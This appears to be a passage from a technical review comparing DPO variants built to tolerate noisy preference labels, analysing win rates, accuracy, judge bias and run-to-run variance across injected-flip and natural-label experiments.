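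These designs go back to work on simulated robots. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built artificial annotators who compare short clips of a robot walking or handling objects. The simulator calculates the true reward of each clip, so the right answer is always known. Earlier studies had simulated annotators who never made a mistake. Lee and colleagues added five others, each of whom departs from this ideal in one way:

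- One picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, however obvious the choice.
- One chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so most errors fall on close pairs.
- One pays more attention to the end of a clip, with each earlier step counting 10% less than the next.
- One reports a tie when the rewards are close.
- One skips the question when neither clip shows the desired behaviour.

Two leading algorithms generally learned well from annotators who gave perfect labels, declared ties or skipped questions, but often did poorly with the two who gave random wrong answers. On a difficult walking task, allowing ties or skips worked better than giving a perfect label to every pair. Studying one weakness at a time isolates its effect, though Lee and colleagues note that perhaps no single weakness describes a real person. Most tests on language models use only the simplest kind of noise, in which every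 label is equally likely to flip.

### Random flips

Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with three runs at each flip rate. They used the reward model Skywork to compare the trained model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means that a method did as well with flips as DPO did without them. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. The table gives win rates in percent after two epochs of training.

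| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| cDPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 |
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

On average, rDPO recovered about half of the performance that DPO lost to the flips. cDPO did worse than DPO, which fits the earlier calculation that smoothing shrinks preferences the flips have already weakened.

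PLC-DPO and RW-DPO stayed above 50% at every flip rate. If they only undid the flips, they should do about as well as DPO on the original labels, but not better. Both were also about three or four points ahead of DPO with no added flips, so at least part of their advantage comes from something else.

Their accuracy on new pairs supports this. On average, the model trained with cDPO ranked 66.2% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 65.2% for DPO, 64.6% for rDPO, 63.0% for RW-DPO and 62.4% for PLC-DPO. This is almost exactly the reverse of the order by win rate. A method that restored the original labels should improve both measures.

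The results also depend on the length of training. After one epoch, RW-DPO's win rate fell from 46.2% at 10% flips to 31.6% at 30%, and PLC-DPO's fell from 44.8% to 32.6%. Both were still ahead of DPO, which fell from 33.6% to 26.4%, but they no longer looked robust to flips. These win rates are all low partly because the comparison model had trained for two epochs.

The one-rate corrections barely differed from DPO after one epoch, with averages of 30.4% for rDPO, 30.0% for DPO and 29.3% for cDPO. This is probably because each loss weights all pairs equally when the margins are zero. AdamW, the optimizer used here, largely cancels any constant factor in the gradient, so the losses produce similar updates until the margins have spread out.

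Cho and colleagues ran a smaller test of PLC-DPO with the same Qwen model. They trained each method once, for one epoch, and compared its answers to the 80 Vicuna benchmark questions with those of DPO trained for one epoch on the original labels.

| Method | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
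| Dr. DPO | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| γ-PO | 51.9 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| RE-PO | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| "rDPO" | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |

Vicuna has only 80 questions, so each win rate has a standard error of about five or six points. That could explain why PLC-DPO did better with 20% flips than with 5%, but not its lead of 23 to 35 points over most of the other methods at 30%. However, PLC-DPO's lead for this model was larger on Vicuna than on the other benchmarks even without added flips.

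The last row, "rDPO", may not be a correction that uses a single flip rate. The paper's list of baselines attributes it to a 2024 study on separating length from quality, not to Chowdhury and colleagues, so its low scores are weak evidence against that kind of correction.

ROPO roughly matched PLC-DPO when Cho and colleagues switched to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and two other datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix. Each method was compared with DPO trained on the same flipped labels. With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 72.3% of comparisons on Nectar and 69.5% on ORPO-mix, while ROPO won 69.3% and 68.7%. At 20%, the two tied on Nectar and ROPO was slightly ahead on ORPO-mix. ROPO never reverses a label, so reversing suspicious labels seems to offer little advantage over reducing their influence or dropping them.

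### Where the corrections land

An earlier section gave the share of each method's corrections that fell on flipped pairs. This share would equal the flip rate if the corrections were random. The table adds the average size of the corrections. For RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues defined the correction of a pair as 1 − w, where w is the pair's reliability weight. For PLC-DPO, they defined it as the weight that the loss puts on the reversed label.

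| Flip rate | RW-DPO, average correction | RW-DPO, share on flipped pairs | PLC-DPO, average correction | PLC-DPO, share on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 26% | 11% | 10% |
| 20% | 4% | 43% | 12% | 20% |
| 30% | 5% | 51% | 10% | 30% |

RW-DPO put 1.7 to 2.6 times as much of its correction on flipped pairs as expected by chance, but the corrections were small. With 20% of the labels flipped, the average reliability weight was about 0.91 for flipped pairs and 0.97 for the others.

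The method flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs at every flip rate, but the share of its flags that were correct rose from 24% when 10% of pairs were flipped to 50% when 30% were, mainly because there were more flipped pairs to find. In the one-epoch runs, which used a lower threshold for suspicion, that share ranged from 17% to 42%.

PLC-DPO achieved the same win rates even though, by this measure, its corrections targeted flipped labels no better than random corrections would. One possible explanation is that the measurement was taken after the model had memorised the flips. Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.731 for random flips, a cumulative figure from a one-epoch run, so the method may have separated flipped from correct labels better during training.

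The other explanation is that a method can get a high win rate in this test without finding the flipped pairs. Both methods' low accuracy on new pairs supports this explanation, as does their lead over DPO when no flips are added. Applying corrections of the same size to randomly chosen pairs would show how much it matters which pairs are corrected.

### Flips determined by features

The test of FA-DPO by Xu and colleagues comes closest to the kind of noise that a single flip rate can't describe. They prepared the UltraFeedback data as follows:

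1. Remove pairs whose scores differ by 0.5 or less, which leaves about 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs.
2. Set up a logistic model with random initial weights that calculates a flip probability from features such as length, perplexity and reward margin.
3. Adjust the model until the desired share of pairs has a flip probability of at least 80%.
4. Flip all of those pairs and leave the rest alone.

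The threshold removes the randomness from flipping. A pair with a calculated flip probability of 81% always flips, but one with 79% never does. When 40% of pairs are flipped overall, the true flip rate is 100% for those pairs and zero for the rest.

This favours FA-DPO, which also uses a logistic model of these features and can reverse labels when the estimated flip rate exceeds 50%. FA-DPO could use only length features in this test, but the perplexity feature also depends on length, so FA-DPO can still infer much of the hidden rule.

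The next table gives the results for Pythia-1B with 40% of the labels flipped. HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's dialogue dataset with better preferred responses. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs ranked correctly, and the win rate compares each model with the same model before preference training.

| Method | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
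|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.9 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 26.9 |
| cDPO | 53.9 | 67.1 | 60.9 | 49.1 |
| rDPO | 47.7 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 54.1 |
| ROPO | 54.1 | 67.3 | 62.0 | 49.2 |
| FA-DPO | 70.8 | 69.8 | 98.8 | 78.6 |

On HH_Golden, the other methods seem to have learned the flipping rule as though it were part of people's preferences. The better response in this dataset is so easy to recognise that DPO ranks 99% of test pairs correctly when trained on the original labels. A model that had also learned the flipping rule perfectly would reverse its answer on 40% of new pairs, which would leave it with an accuracy of about 60%. The other methods scored close to that, between 57% and 62%.

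Random flips reduced accuracy far less. In the test by Luo and colleagues, flipping 30% of the labels at random lowered DPO's accuracy only from 66.7% to 65.3%.

FA-DPO also learns a fixed flipping rule more easily when the rule affects more pairs. Its accuracy on UltraFeedback was 67.2% with 10% of labels flipped, 69.8% with 20%, and about 71% with 30% and 40%. DPO's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 51.9% over the same range.

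The win rates on UltraFeedback are less impressive. With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO led ROPO and cDPO by less than three points. DPO's win rate was higher with 40% flipped than with 20% (64.4% versus 56.4%), so beating the untrained model apparently depends on more than which response in each pair is labeled as preferred.

The methods differed more on larger models. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 68.5% with FA-DPO and about 56% with DPO, cDPO and rDPO. Mistral-7B's win rate was 59.0% with FA-DPO and 45.0% with SimPO, the best alternative. But with 20% of labels flipped, FA-DPO led cDPO by only 0.6 points on Llama.

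These results show that FA-DPO can learn and reverse a rule close to the one it assumes, but not that it can handle labels from tired annotators, whose error rate might rise gradually with length towards 50%. The rule also flips labels in both directions equally, so it doesn't represent a bias towards longer responses.

The simulations by Luo and colleagues described earlier use a more gradual kind of feature-dependent noise, in which the chance of a flip increases with a feature unrelated to the true preference. If the features are skewed, these flips pull the learned weights in the wrong direction. The table adds other methods to the earlier comparison of DPO and RW-DPO and shows the angle between the learned and true weights, which was 9° with correct labels.

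| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.9 | 24.3 | 37.0 | 58.2 |
| rDPO | 15.9 | 24.5 | 37.1 | 58.2 |
| Exact likelihood with one rate | 14.3 | 22.1 | 35.9 | 58.5 |
| PLC-DPO | 14.6 | 22.6 | 36.3 | 58.8 |
| RW-DPO | 13.9 | 21.5 | 35.8 | 58.6 |

None of these methods removes much of the bias. If comparisons were spread evenly in all directions, an angle of 58° would mean ranking about a third of them wrongly. RW-DPO is less than one degree better than the exact likelihood at every rate, even though the exact likelihood uses one flip rate for all pairs. The simulation doesn't include FA-DPO, so it can't show whether modelling the feature directly would help.

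When labels were flipped at random, the exact likelihood did about as well as RW-DPO. Averaged over all flip rates, the error in its learned weights was 38.5% of the true weights' size, compared with 38.1% for RW-DPO, 40.6% for rDPO and 63.2% for DPO. It estimated the direction of the weights slightly more accurately than RW-DPO did.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several kinds of feature-dependent noise on simulated robot control tasks, and existing algorithms for removing noise also had difficulty detecting it. The paper describes similarities between this noise and feedback from AI models that judge images, so the problem may not be confined to simulations.

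### Flips that depend on difficulty

Flips are easiest to find when they occur only on pairs where one response is clearly better, as when an annotator clicks the wrong response. Luo and colleagues simulated this by flipping 5% or 10% of the labels, all on pairs with a large true margin. When that margin was at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and only 0.8% of the correct labels. PLC-DPO treated 99% of the flips as flips, but also 15% of the correct labels.

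Yet finding the flips hardly improved the learned preferences. The weights RW-DPO learned were 5.3° from the true direction, the same as those learned with the exact likelihood and a single flip rate. DPO's were 8.6° away. Under the exact likelihood, a label that strongly contradicts the model already has little influence, so identifying it as a flip adds little.

RW-DPO's flags were right 91% of the time in this simulation, but at most half of the time on the language model. The simulation has a reward model of exactly the right form and many pairs with very large margins, so wrong labels are far easier to detect.

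In the hard-pair test described earlier, PLC-DPO's flip share picked out the flipped labels no better than guessing at flip rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. It did better only at 30%, with an AUROC of 0.592. The paper doesn't define what makes a pair hard.

Cho and colleagues instead emphasise that the average flip share over all pairs rose from 27% to 47% as the flip rate rose from 5% to 30%. This shows that PLC-DPO treated the labels as less reliable overall. But the flip share of unflipped labels also rose, from 28% to 43%. At the 30% flip rate, these labels received about 65% of the total flip share.

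Cho and colleagues also added ties by replacing up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, then randomly marking one response in each as the winner. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data was 58.3% without added ties, 64.4% with 20% and 68.5% with 30%. The win rate of RE-PO, which can treat a label only as correct or reversed, rose from 46.8% to 51.6%.

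PLC-DPO's lead could have grown because DPO was learning from more meaningless labels, even if ties didn't improve the model. The tie state may not be responsible for the lead either. As described earlier, a trained model gave equal-score pairs only a slightly higher tie share than other pairs, and PLC-DPO can also weaken a tied pair's effect on training by balancing the clean and flip shares against each other.

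Chittepu and colleagues made flips more likely on close comparisons in a test of DPO-PoP, but they didn't flip any preferences between responses. They flipped the answers to a different question, namely which of two preferences is stronger. If the strengths differ by g, the answer is correct with probability

σ( g / τ ),

where a higher τ means more noise. For DPO-PoP with random matching, raising τ from 1 to 16 increased accuracy from 67.2% to 69.5% and the win rate against DPO from 56% to 59%.

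The researchers conclude that the method is robust to this noise. But at τ = 16, even a strength difference of four points gives the correct answer only 56% of the time. If making the answers nearly random does no harm compared with τ = 1, the answers at τ = 1 may already have contributed little. In the main experiment, where the strength labels had no added noise, the win rate was 62%. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the method handles wrong preference labels, and it doesn't include a one-rate correction for comparison.

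### Did the one-rate corrections get a fair test?

Luo and colleagues gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate in their language-model test, an advantage no developer has in practice. The PACMR-DPO experiments described earlier also gave rDPO the true rate. In both tests the flips were uniform, as these corrections assume, and rDPO did better than DPO but worse than the methods that adjust for each pair.

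In their simulations, Luo and colleagues instead used a set of correct labels to choose every method's settings. The one-rate corrections could therefore be given a flip rate that worked well, but the methods they were compared with had the same advantage.

The main text of the FA-DPO paper doesn't give the flip rates used for cDPO and rDPO. Even the correct average flip rate would not have solved the problem for these two methods, because the labels in that test were either always or never flipped.

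The most important method missing from the language-model tests is the exact likelihood with a single flip rate, which nearly matched RW-DPO in the simulations. The closest substitute is RE-PO, whose standard form gives the same update if the flip rate is the same. RE-PO did much worse than PLC-DPO in the tests by Cho and colleagues.

The size of the margins may explain this more than the use of a single rate does. These tests set β to 0.01, so a difference of 10 between the two log-ratios produces a margin of only 0.1. The model then gives the reported label a probability of 52%, which provides almost no evidence for or against a flip under Bayes' rule. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO avoid this by standardising the margins before using them to identify suspect labels. A test would have to use the same standardised margins in the exact likelihood to separate the two effects.

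## Do these methods beat one-rate corrections on naturally noisy data?

On unaltered data, methods that treat each pair separately often beat DPO. It is harder to tell whether they also beat corrections with a single flip rate, partly because several papers don't make clear which correction the researchers ran or what flip rate they used.

Without injected flips, nobody knows which labels are wrong, so researchers can only measure how often a trained model's rankings match the labels on held-out pairs and how often a judge prefers the model's responses. But the held-out labels contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels, and the judge is usually another model with its own biases.

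### FA-DPO on the original labels

Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on two datasets without flipping any labels, and let FA-DPO use all six of its features. The language model DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. The table gives the results in percent.

| Method | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
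|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 67.0 | 98.9 | 87.0 |
| cDPO | 67.2 | 66.7 | 99.2 | 88.4 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 65.6 | 96.8 | 77.3 |
| ROPO | 70.8 | 66.8 | 98.8 | 70.5 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 66.9 | 99.6 | 88.7 |

On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO's accuracy was 2.9 points higher than rDPO's. The test set has about 1,400 pairs, so the choice of pairs alone makes each accuracy uncertain by about 1.2 points. The researchers averaged accuracy over five random draws of 1,000 test pairs, but the draws overlap so much that averaging adds little precision. The paper doesn't report the spread between training runs. The test set also leaves out pairs whose scores differ by half a point or less, so the accuracies provide almost no evidence about near ties.

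The higher accuracy did not lead to better responses. The five win rates on UltraFeedback are within 1.4 points of each other, and plain DPO has the highest. One reason may be that the judge was told to decide by harmlessness first and then honesty, whereas Sun and colleagues note that UltraFeedback's scores also cover helpfulness and following instructions.

On HH_Golden, cDPO came within 0.4 points of FA-DPO on both measures, and rDPO did worse than DPO. Almost every label in this dataset is right, so nearly any flip rate would be too high, and an overestimate makes rDPO exaggerate preferences. The paper doesn't list a flip rate for either correction among its training settings.

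### PLC-DPO's 57 comparisons

Cho and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with three models, four training datasets and up to seven benchmarks. They trained models with each method for one epoch and used the reward model Skywork to compare the responses with those of models trained with DPO on the same data. A win rate of 50% means no improvement on DPO. The table gives the average win rates.

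| Training data | Combinations | "rDPO" | RE-PO | Dr. DPO | γ-PO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 45.4 | 48.0 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| HH_Golden | 15 | 78.9 | 50.4 | 52.7 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 74.3 |
| Nectar | 14 | 49.2 | 49.9 | 48.5 | 48.7 | 34.6 | 50.6 |
| ORPO-mix | 7 | 48.1 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 48.9 | 50.2 |
| All | 57 | 55.5 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 60.5 |

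PLC-DPO leads "rDPO" by five points overall, but only because it is 15 points ahead on UltraFeedback. It is almost five points behind on HH_Golden, and on Nectar and ORPO-mix it does about as well as plain DPO.

The paper's "rDPO" won 79% of comparisons with DPO on HH_Golden, but it may not be Chowdhury and colleagues' rDPO. The paper credits it to Park and colleagues, whose method adjusts the margin for the difference in length between the two responses, and the appendix gives neither the loss nor a flip rate. The researchers used the TRL library, whose default flip rate of zero makes Chowdhury's rDPO identical to DPO, so that setting could not have produced the 79%. They must have run either the length method or Chowdhury's rDPO with a flip rate they don't report. The length method is somewhat more likely, because Xu and colleagues found that Chowdhury's rDPO did worse than DPO on HH_Golden,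 although Xu and colleagues used a smaller model and a different judge.

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO, a per-pair method, with cDPO, which uses one flip rate for all pairs, on UltraFeedback with Phi-2 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Averaged over these three models and seven benchmarks, PLC-DPO had a win rate of 59.0% and cDPO had 46.1%. This is the largest advantage of a per-pair method over a known one-rate correction on unaltered data, but the paper doesn't say which flip rate cDPO used.

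The other is RE-PO, which can learn a separate reliability for each annotator (*RE-PO*, 2025). UltraFeedback's labels all come from the scores of one annotator, GPT-4, so RE-PO should amount to the exact likelihood with a flip rate learned from the data. It nearly matched PLC-DPO on the smallest Qwen model, averaging 53.4% against 54.2%, but fell to 44.0% on the 7-billion-parameter model. As explained earlier, the low β in these tests makes the margins too small for such a method to detect suspicious labels.

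### Results on human labels

GPT-4's errors may not resemble people's. In another test, Cho and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on Anthropic's original human-labelled dialogue data. PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO was 56.5%, compared with 53.1% for ROPO, 52.0% for "rDPO" and 46.7% for RE-PO.

Training on this dataset eventually made the model worse under every method, because the responses in it are older and poorer than what the model could already write. PLC-DPO's decline started later. About 45% of the way through training, its win rate on prompts like those in the training data was 87.8%, compared with 62.0% to 73.8% for the other methods. Some of its advantage may therefore come from learning less from bad responses, whichever response in a pair the label favours.

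In the tests by Wu and colleagues described earlier, Dr. DPO was also slightly more accurate than rDPO on the same human labels. UNM-DPO and the reward models with two quality thresholds did well on human labels, but those results compare them with DPO and ordinary Bradley–Terry models, not with one-rate corrections.

### γ-PO and a correction under the wrong name

Sun and colleagues also compared γ-PO with a method they call rDPO, but the formula they give for it, both in the text and in their table of settings, is the one for cDPO. If their code follows that formula, the experiment compares γ-PO with label smoothing. They list the length method of Park and colleagues separately, so "rDPO" does not refer to that method here.

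The next table shows each model's average of three scores: the length-adjusted and raw win rates on AlpacaEval, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

| Model | DPO | cDPO, printed as rDPO | β-DPO | γ-PO with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 42.0 | 42.9 | 42.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.9 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 44.2 | 41.6 | 45.7 |

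γ-PO is ahead of cDPO by 1.3 points on average, and most of that comes from Gemma. On the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score alone, its lead is 2.4 points on Gemma and at most 0.3 on the other three models, with standard errors of more than one point. When the researchers added the same two ideas to SimPO instead of DPO, γ-PO's lead was about two points on both Llama and Mistral.

cDPO had a fairer chance here than in the other papers. Sun and colleagues tried flip rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and also searched over β and the learning rate. With that tuning, cDPO beat DPO on three of the four models, whereas in the tests by Cho and colleagues it usually lost to DPO.

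These labels come from ArmoRM, so they contain no annotator noise. Smoothing still raised Qwen's win rate on Arena-Hard from 54.3% to 65.2%, and γ-PO raised it to 68.4%. ArmoRM can be wrong, but gains this large suggest that both methods also help in ways other than correcting for label noise.

### How the flip rate was chosen

A one-rate correction works well only if its flip rate is set well, and the right rate is unknown for unaltered data. A fair comparison would tune each method on the same validation data and include zero among the flip rates tried.

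Simulations by Luo and colleagues show why one-rate corrections should be allowed to use a flip rate of zero. They used correct labels to choose every method's settings, and one set of simulations had no flips. In that set, the error in the learned weights, relative to the size of the true weights, was 16.2% for DPO, 17.8% for RW-DPO, 25.0% for PLC-DPO, 31.1% for the exact likelihood and 44.5% for rDPO. Both one-rate corrections did much worse than RW-DPO because they had to assume that some labels were wrong. At a flip rate of zero, both are identical to DPO and would have matched its error, the lowest of all.

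In their experiment with a language model, Luo and colleagues gave cDPO and rDPO the injected flip rate. When no flips are injected, that rate is zero and both methods are identical to DPO, so the paper has no separate results for them on the original labels. Zero is probably too low for UltraFeedback, since some of its original labels are presumably wrong.

The per-pair methods also had advantages in these comparisons. Cho and colleagues used the most aggressive of three sets of PLC-DPO settings throughout, which avoids tuning for each benchmark, but their appendix compares the three sets on the same benchmarks they use to report results. In the test described earlier, Selective DPO beat smoothing that assumed 40% of the labels were wrong.

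### How much results vary between runs

Cho and colleagues trained three methods on UltraFeedback with three random seeds each and compared all the models with one fixed DPO model. The table gives the average win rate and its standard deviation across seeds.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.6 ± 2.7 | 46.9 ± 3.1 | 41.3 ± 7.8 |
| ROPO | 58.1 ± 0.9 | 55.8 ± 0.5 | 58.5 ± 2.5 |
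| PLC-DPO | 59.4 ± 1.5 | 54.8 ± 1.6 | 66.3 ± 7.0 |

The fixed model is one of the three DPO runs and should score 50% against itself, so the other two runs must have averaged only 37% on Vicuna. Retraining the same method with a different seed can therefore lower the score by 13 points on this small benchmark. On the two larger benchmarks, ROPO and PLC-DPO are both clearly ahead of DPO and about equal to each other.

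In the paper's main results, PLC-DPO's win rates for the larger Qwen model on these three benchmarks average 65.7%. Later in the paper, a study of the method's settings reports an average of 58.3% for the default settings with the same model and benchmarks. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is larger than PLC-DPO's overall lead over "rDPO". Still, all 24 alternative settings in that study beat DPO, with averages between 52.9% and 64.4%.

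The language-model experiment by Luo and colleagues is an independent check of PLC-DPO, because they used its code, settings and judge. Their results without injected flips are below, with all win rates measured against DPO after two epochs.

| Method | Win rate, one epoch | Win rate, two epochs | Accuracy, one epoch | Accuracy, two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.8 | 50.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
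| PLC-DPO | 48.5 | 53.8 | 61.6 | 64.0 |
| RW-DPO | 48.8 | 52.8 | 62.4 | 65.1 |

The win rates vary by about one point or less between seeds, so seed variation doesn't explain the advantage over DPO that this judge found. But both methods agree with the held-out labels less often than DPO does, and their lead in win rate shrinks from about 11 points to between three and four when training is twice as long.

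### Faster training and smaller margins

The shrinking lead suggests that PLC-DPO and RW-DPO partly do what DPO does, but faster. Each performs almost as well after one epoch as DPO does after two. All of Cho and colleagues' main results come from one epoch of training, when this extra speed helps most.

These methods may move the model faster because they down-weight or reverse the pairs that contradict it. Gradients from conflicting pairs partly cancel, so removing much of the conflict leaves gradients that point in more similar directions. Because the optimizer rescales its steps to the typical size of the gradient, the model then moves further. This would happen whether or not the contradicted labels were wrong. Comparing the methods at the same distance from the reference model, instead of after the same number of epochs, would show how much of the gain comes from faster movement.

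On HH_Golden, PLC-DPO seems to help for nearly the opposite reason. It beats DPO by the widest margin on this dataset, even though there are almost no wrong labels to correct. With Mistral-7B and Anthropic's dialogue prompts, PLC-DPO won 99.4% of comparisons against DPO and "rDPO" won 98.9%, while the other four methods won between 48% and 52%. An ordinary improvement in quality would not produce a 99% win rate, so the DPO model and the models trained with the other four methods had probably begun to write broken or useless responses.

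PLC-DPO may have prevented this by limiting the margins, since it can put weight on the reversed label even for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. When every label is right, this works as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. Label smoothing, which cDPO uses, is the simplest form of such regularization. Testing cDPO with several flip rates on HH_Golden would show whether PLC-DPO improves on label smoothing there.

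Cho and colleagues tested which parts of PLC-DPO matter on UltraFeedback by removing one part at a time and retraining the smaller Qwen model. The table gives average win rates against DPO on four benchmarks.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0 |
| Without the tie state | 57.6 |
| Without standardised margins | 57.5 |
| Only lower weights for uncertain pairs | 53.4 |
| Without the flip state | 51.6 |
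| Only rescaled margins | 51.2 |
| Without the warm-up and the limit on uncertain corrections | 48.9 |

The researchers saw the clearest pattern on these four benchmarks. Over all seven, the full method averages 54.2% for this model. Even so, removing the flip state causes a large drop of seven points, and lowering weights alone achieves less than half of the full gain.

Reversing labels therefore matters, and so does the choice of which pairs to reverse. cDPO, which puts the same share of weight on the reversed label for every pair, averaged only 46.3% for this model. But these results don't show that the reversed labels were mistakes. As described earlier, RW-DPO's win rate did not fall when Luo and colleagues flipped more labels, even though the method found only about a third of the flips, so much of its gain probably comes from something other than correcting labels.

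### The judge's taste

Skywork was used to judge the responses in the main results for PLC-DPO. It was also the separate reward model used to test whether the flip share predicts disagreement with the dataset's labels. Skywork disagreed with 22.9% of 8,000 unaltered UltraFeedback labels, and the flip share tended to be higher where the disagreement was stronger, with a rank correlation of 0.56.

PLC-DPO doesn't use Skywork's scores during training, but it weakens or reverses many of the labels that those scores contradict. This moves the training data closer to Skywork's preferences, which would explain why the method raises win rates when Skywork is the judge and lowers agreement with the dataset's own labels. Skywork may be right about these pairs, in which case PLC-DPO is correcting real errors in GPT-4's scores. Or, as noted earlier, the two models may share a bias.

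PLC-DPO's advantage was smaller with a different judge. Cho and colleagues used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare responses from the larger Qwen model on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and the 80 Vicuna questions.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Skywork | AlpacaEval 2, Claude | Vicuna, Skywork | Vicuna, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rDPO" | 48.8 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 48.8 |
| γ-PO | 51.4 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 52.5 |
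| ROPO | 58.9 | 56.5 | 71.9 | 55.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 61.4 | 56.8 | 76.9 | 61.3 |

PLC-DPO's lead over DPO falls from 11 points to 7 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 27 to 11 on Vicuna. Its lead over ROPO on AlpacaEval 2 almost disappears. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the lead over DPO in Claude's judgments on AlpacaEval 2 is probably real.

Longer responses could account for some of the remaining lead. Cho and colleagues' tables contain no length-adjusted win rates. Sun and colleagues adjust for length on AlpacaEval, where γ-PO's advantage over smoothing nearly disappears on three of four models.

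### Do the weights follow human disagreement?

MultiPref has several labels per pair, so it can be used to check a method against human judgments. Cho and colleagues calculated PLC-DPO's tie share for all 10,461 MultiPref pairs, using a model trained only on UltraFeedback. The average tie share was only about two percentage points higher for pairs that annotators most often called ties than for unanimous pairs.

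This difference is statistically clear because there are so many pairs, but it is too small to be of much use for a single pair. In the related test on UltraFeedback, a randomly chosen pair of responses with identical scores had a higher tie share than an ordinary pair 62% of the time, and a higher flip share 66% of the time. Both shares depend only on the margin, so an ordinary DPO model's margins might follow human disagreement just as well.

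The MultiPref test also doesn't show that these shares improve training. A more direct test would train each method on one annotator's label per pair and score it on new pairs against the majority vote of several annotators. This test would not rely on a reward model to judge the results, and the majority vote would remove most random errors by single annotators, though not a bias shared by most annotators. None of the comparisons in this section uses such a test.

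The test set would also need to be fairly large. If two methods rank a tenth of the test pairs differently, detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes about 4,000 pairs. MultiPref is big enough for that, but setting those pairs aside would leave only about 6,000 for training, compared with the roughly 20,000 that Luo and colleagues used.
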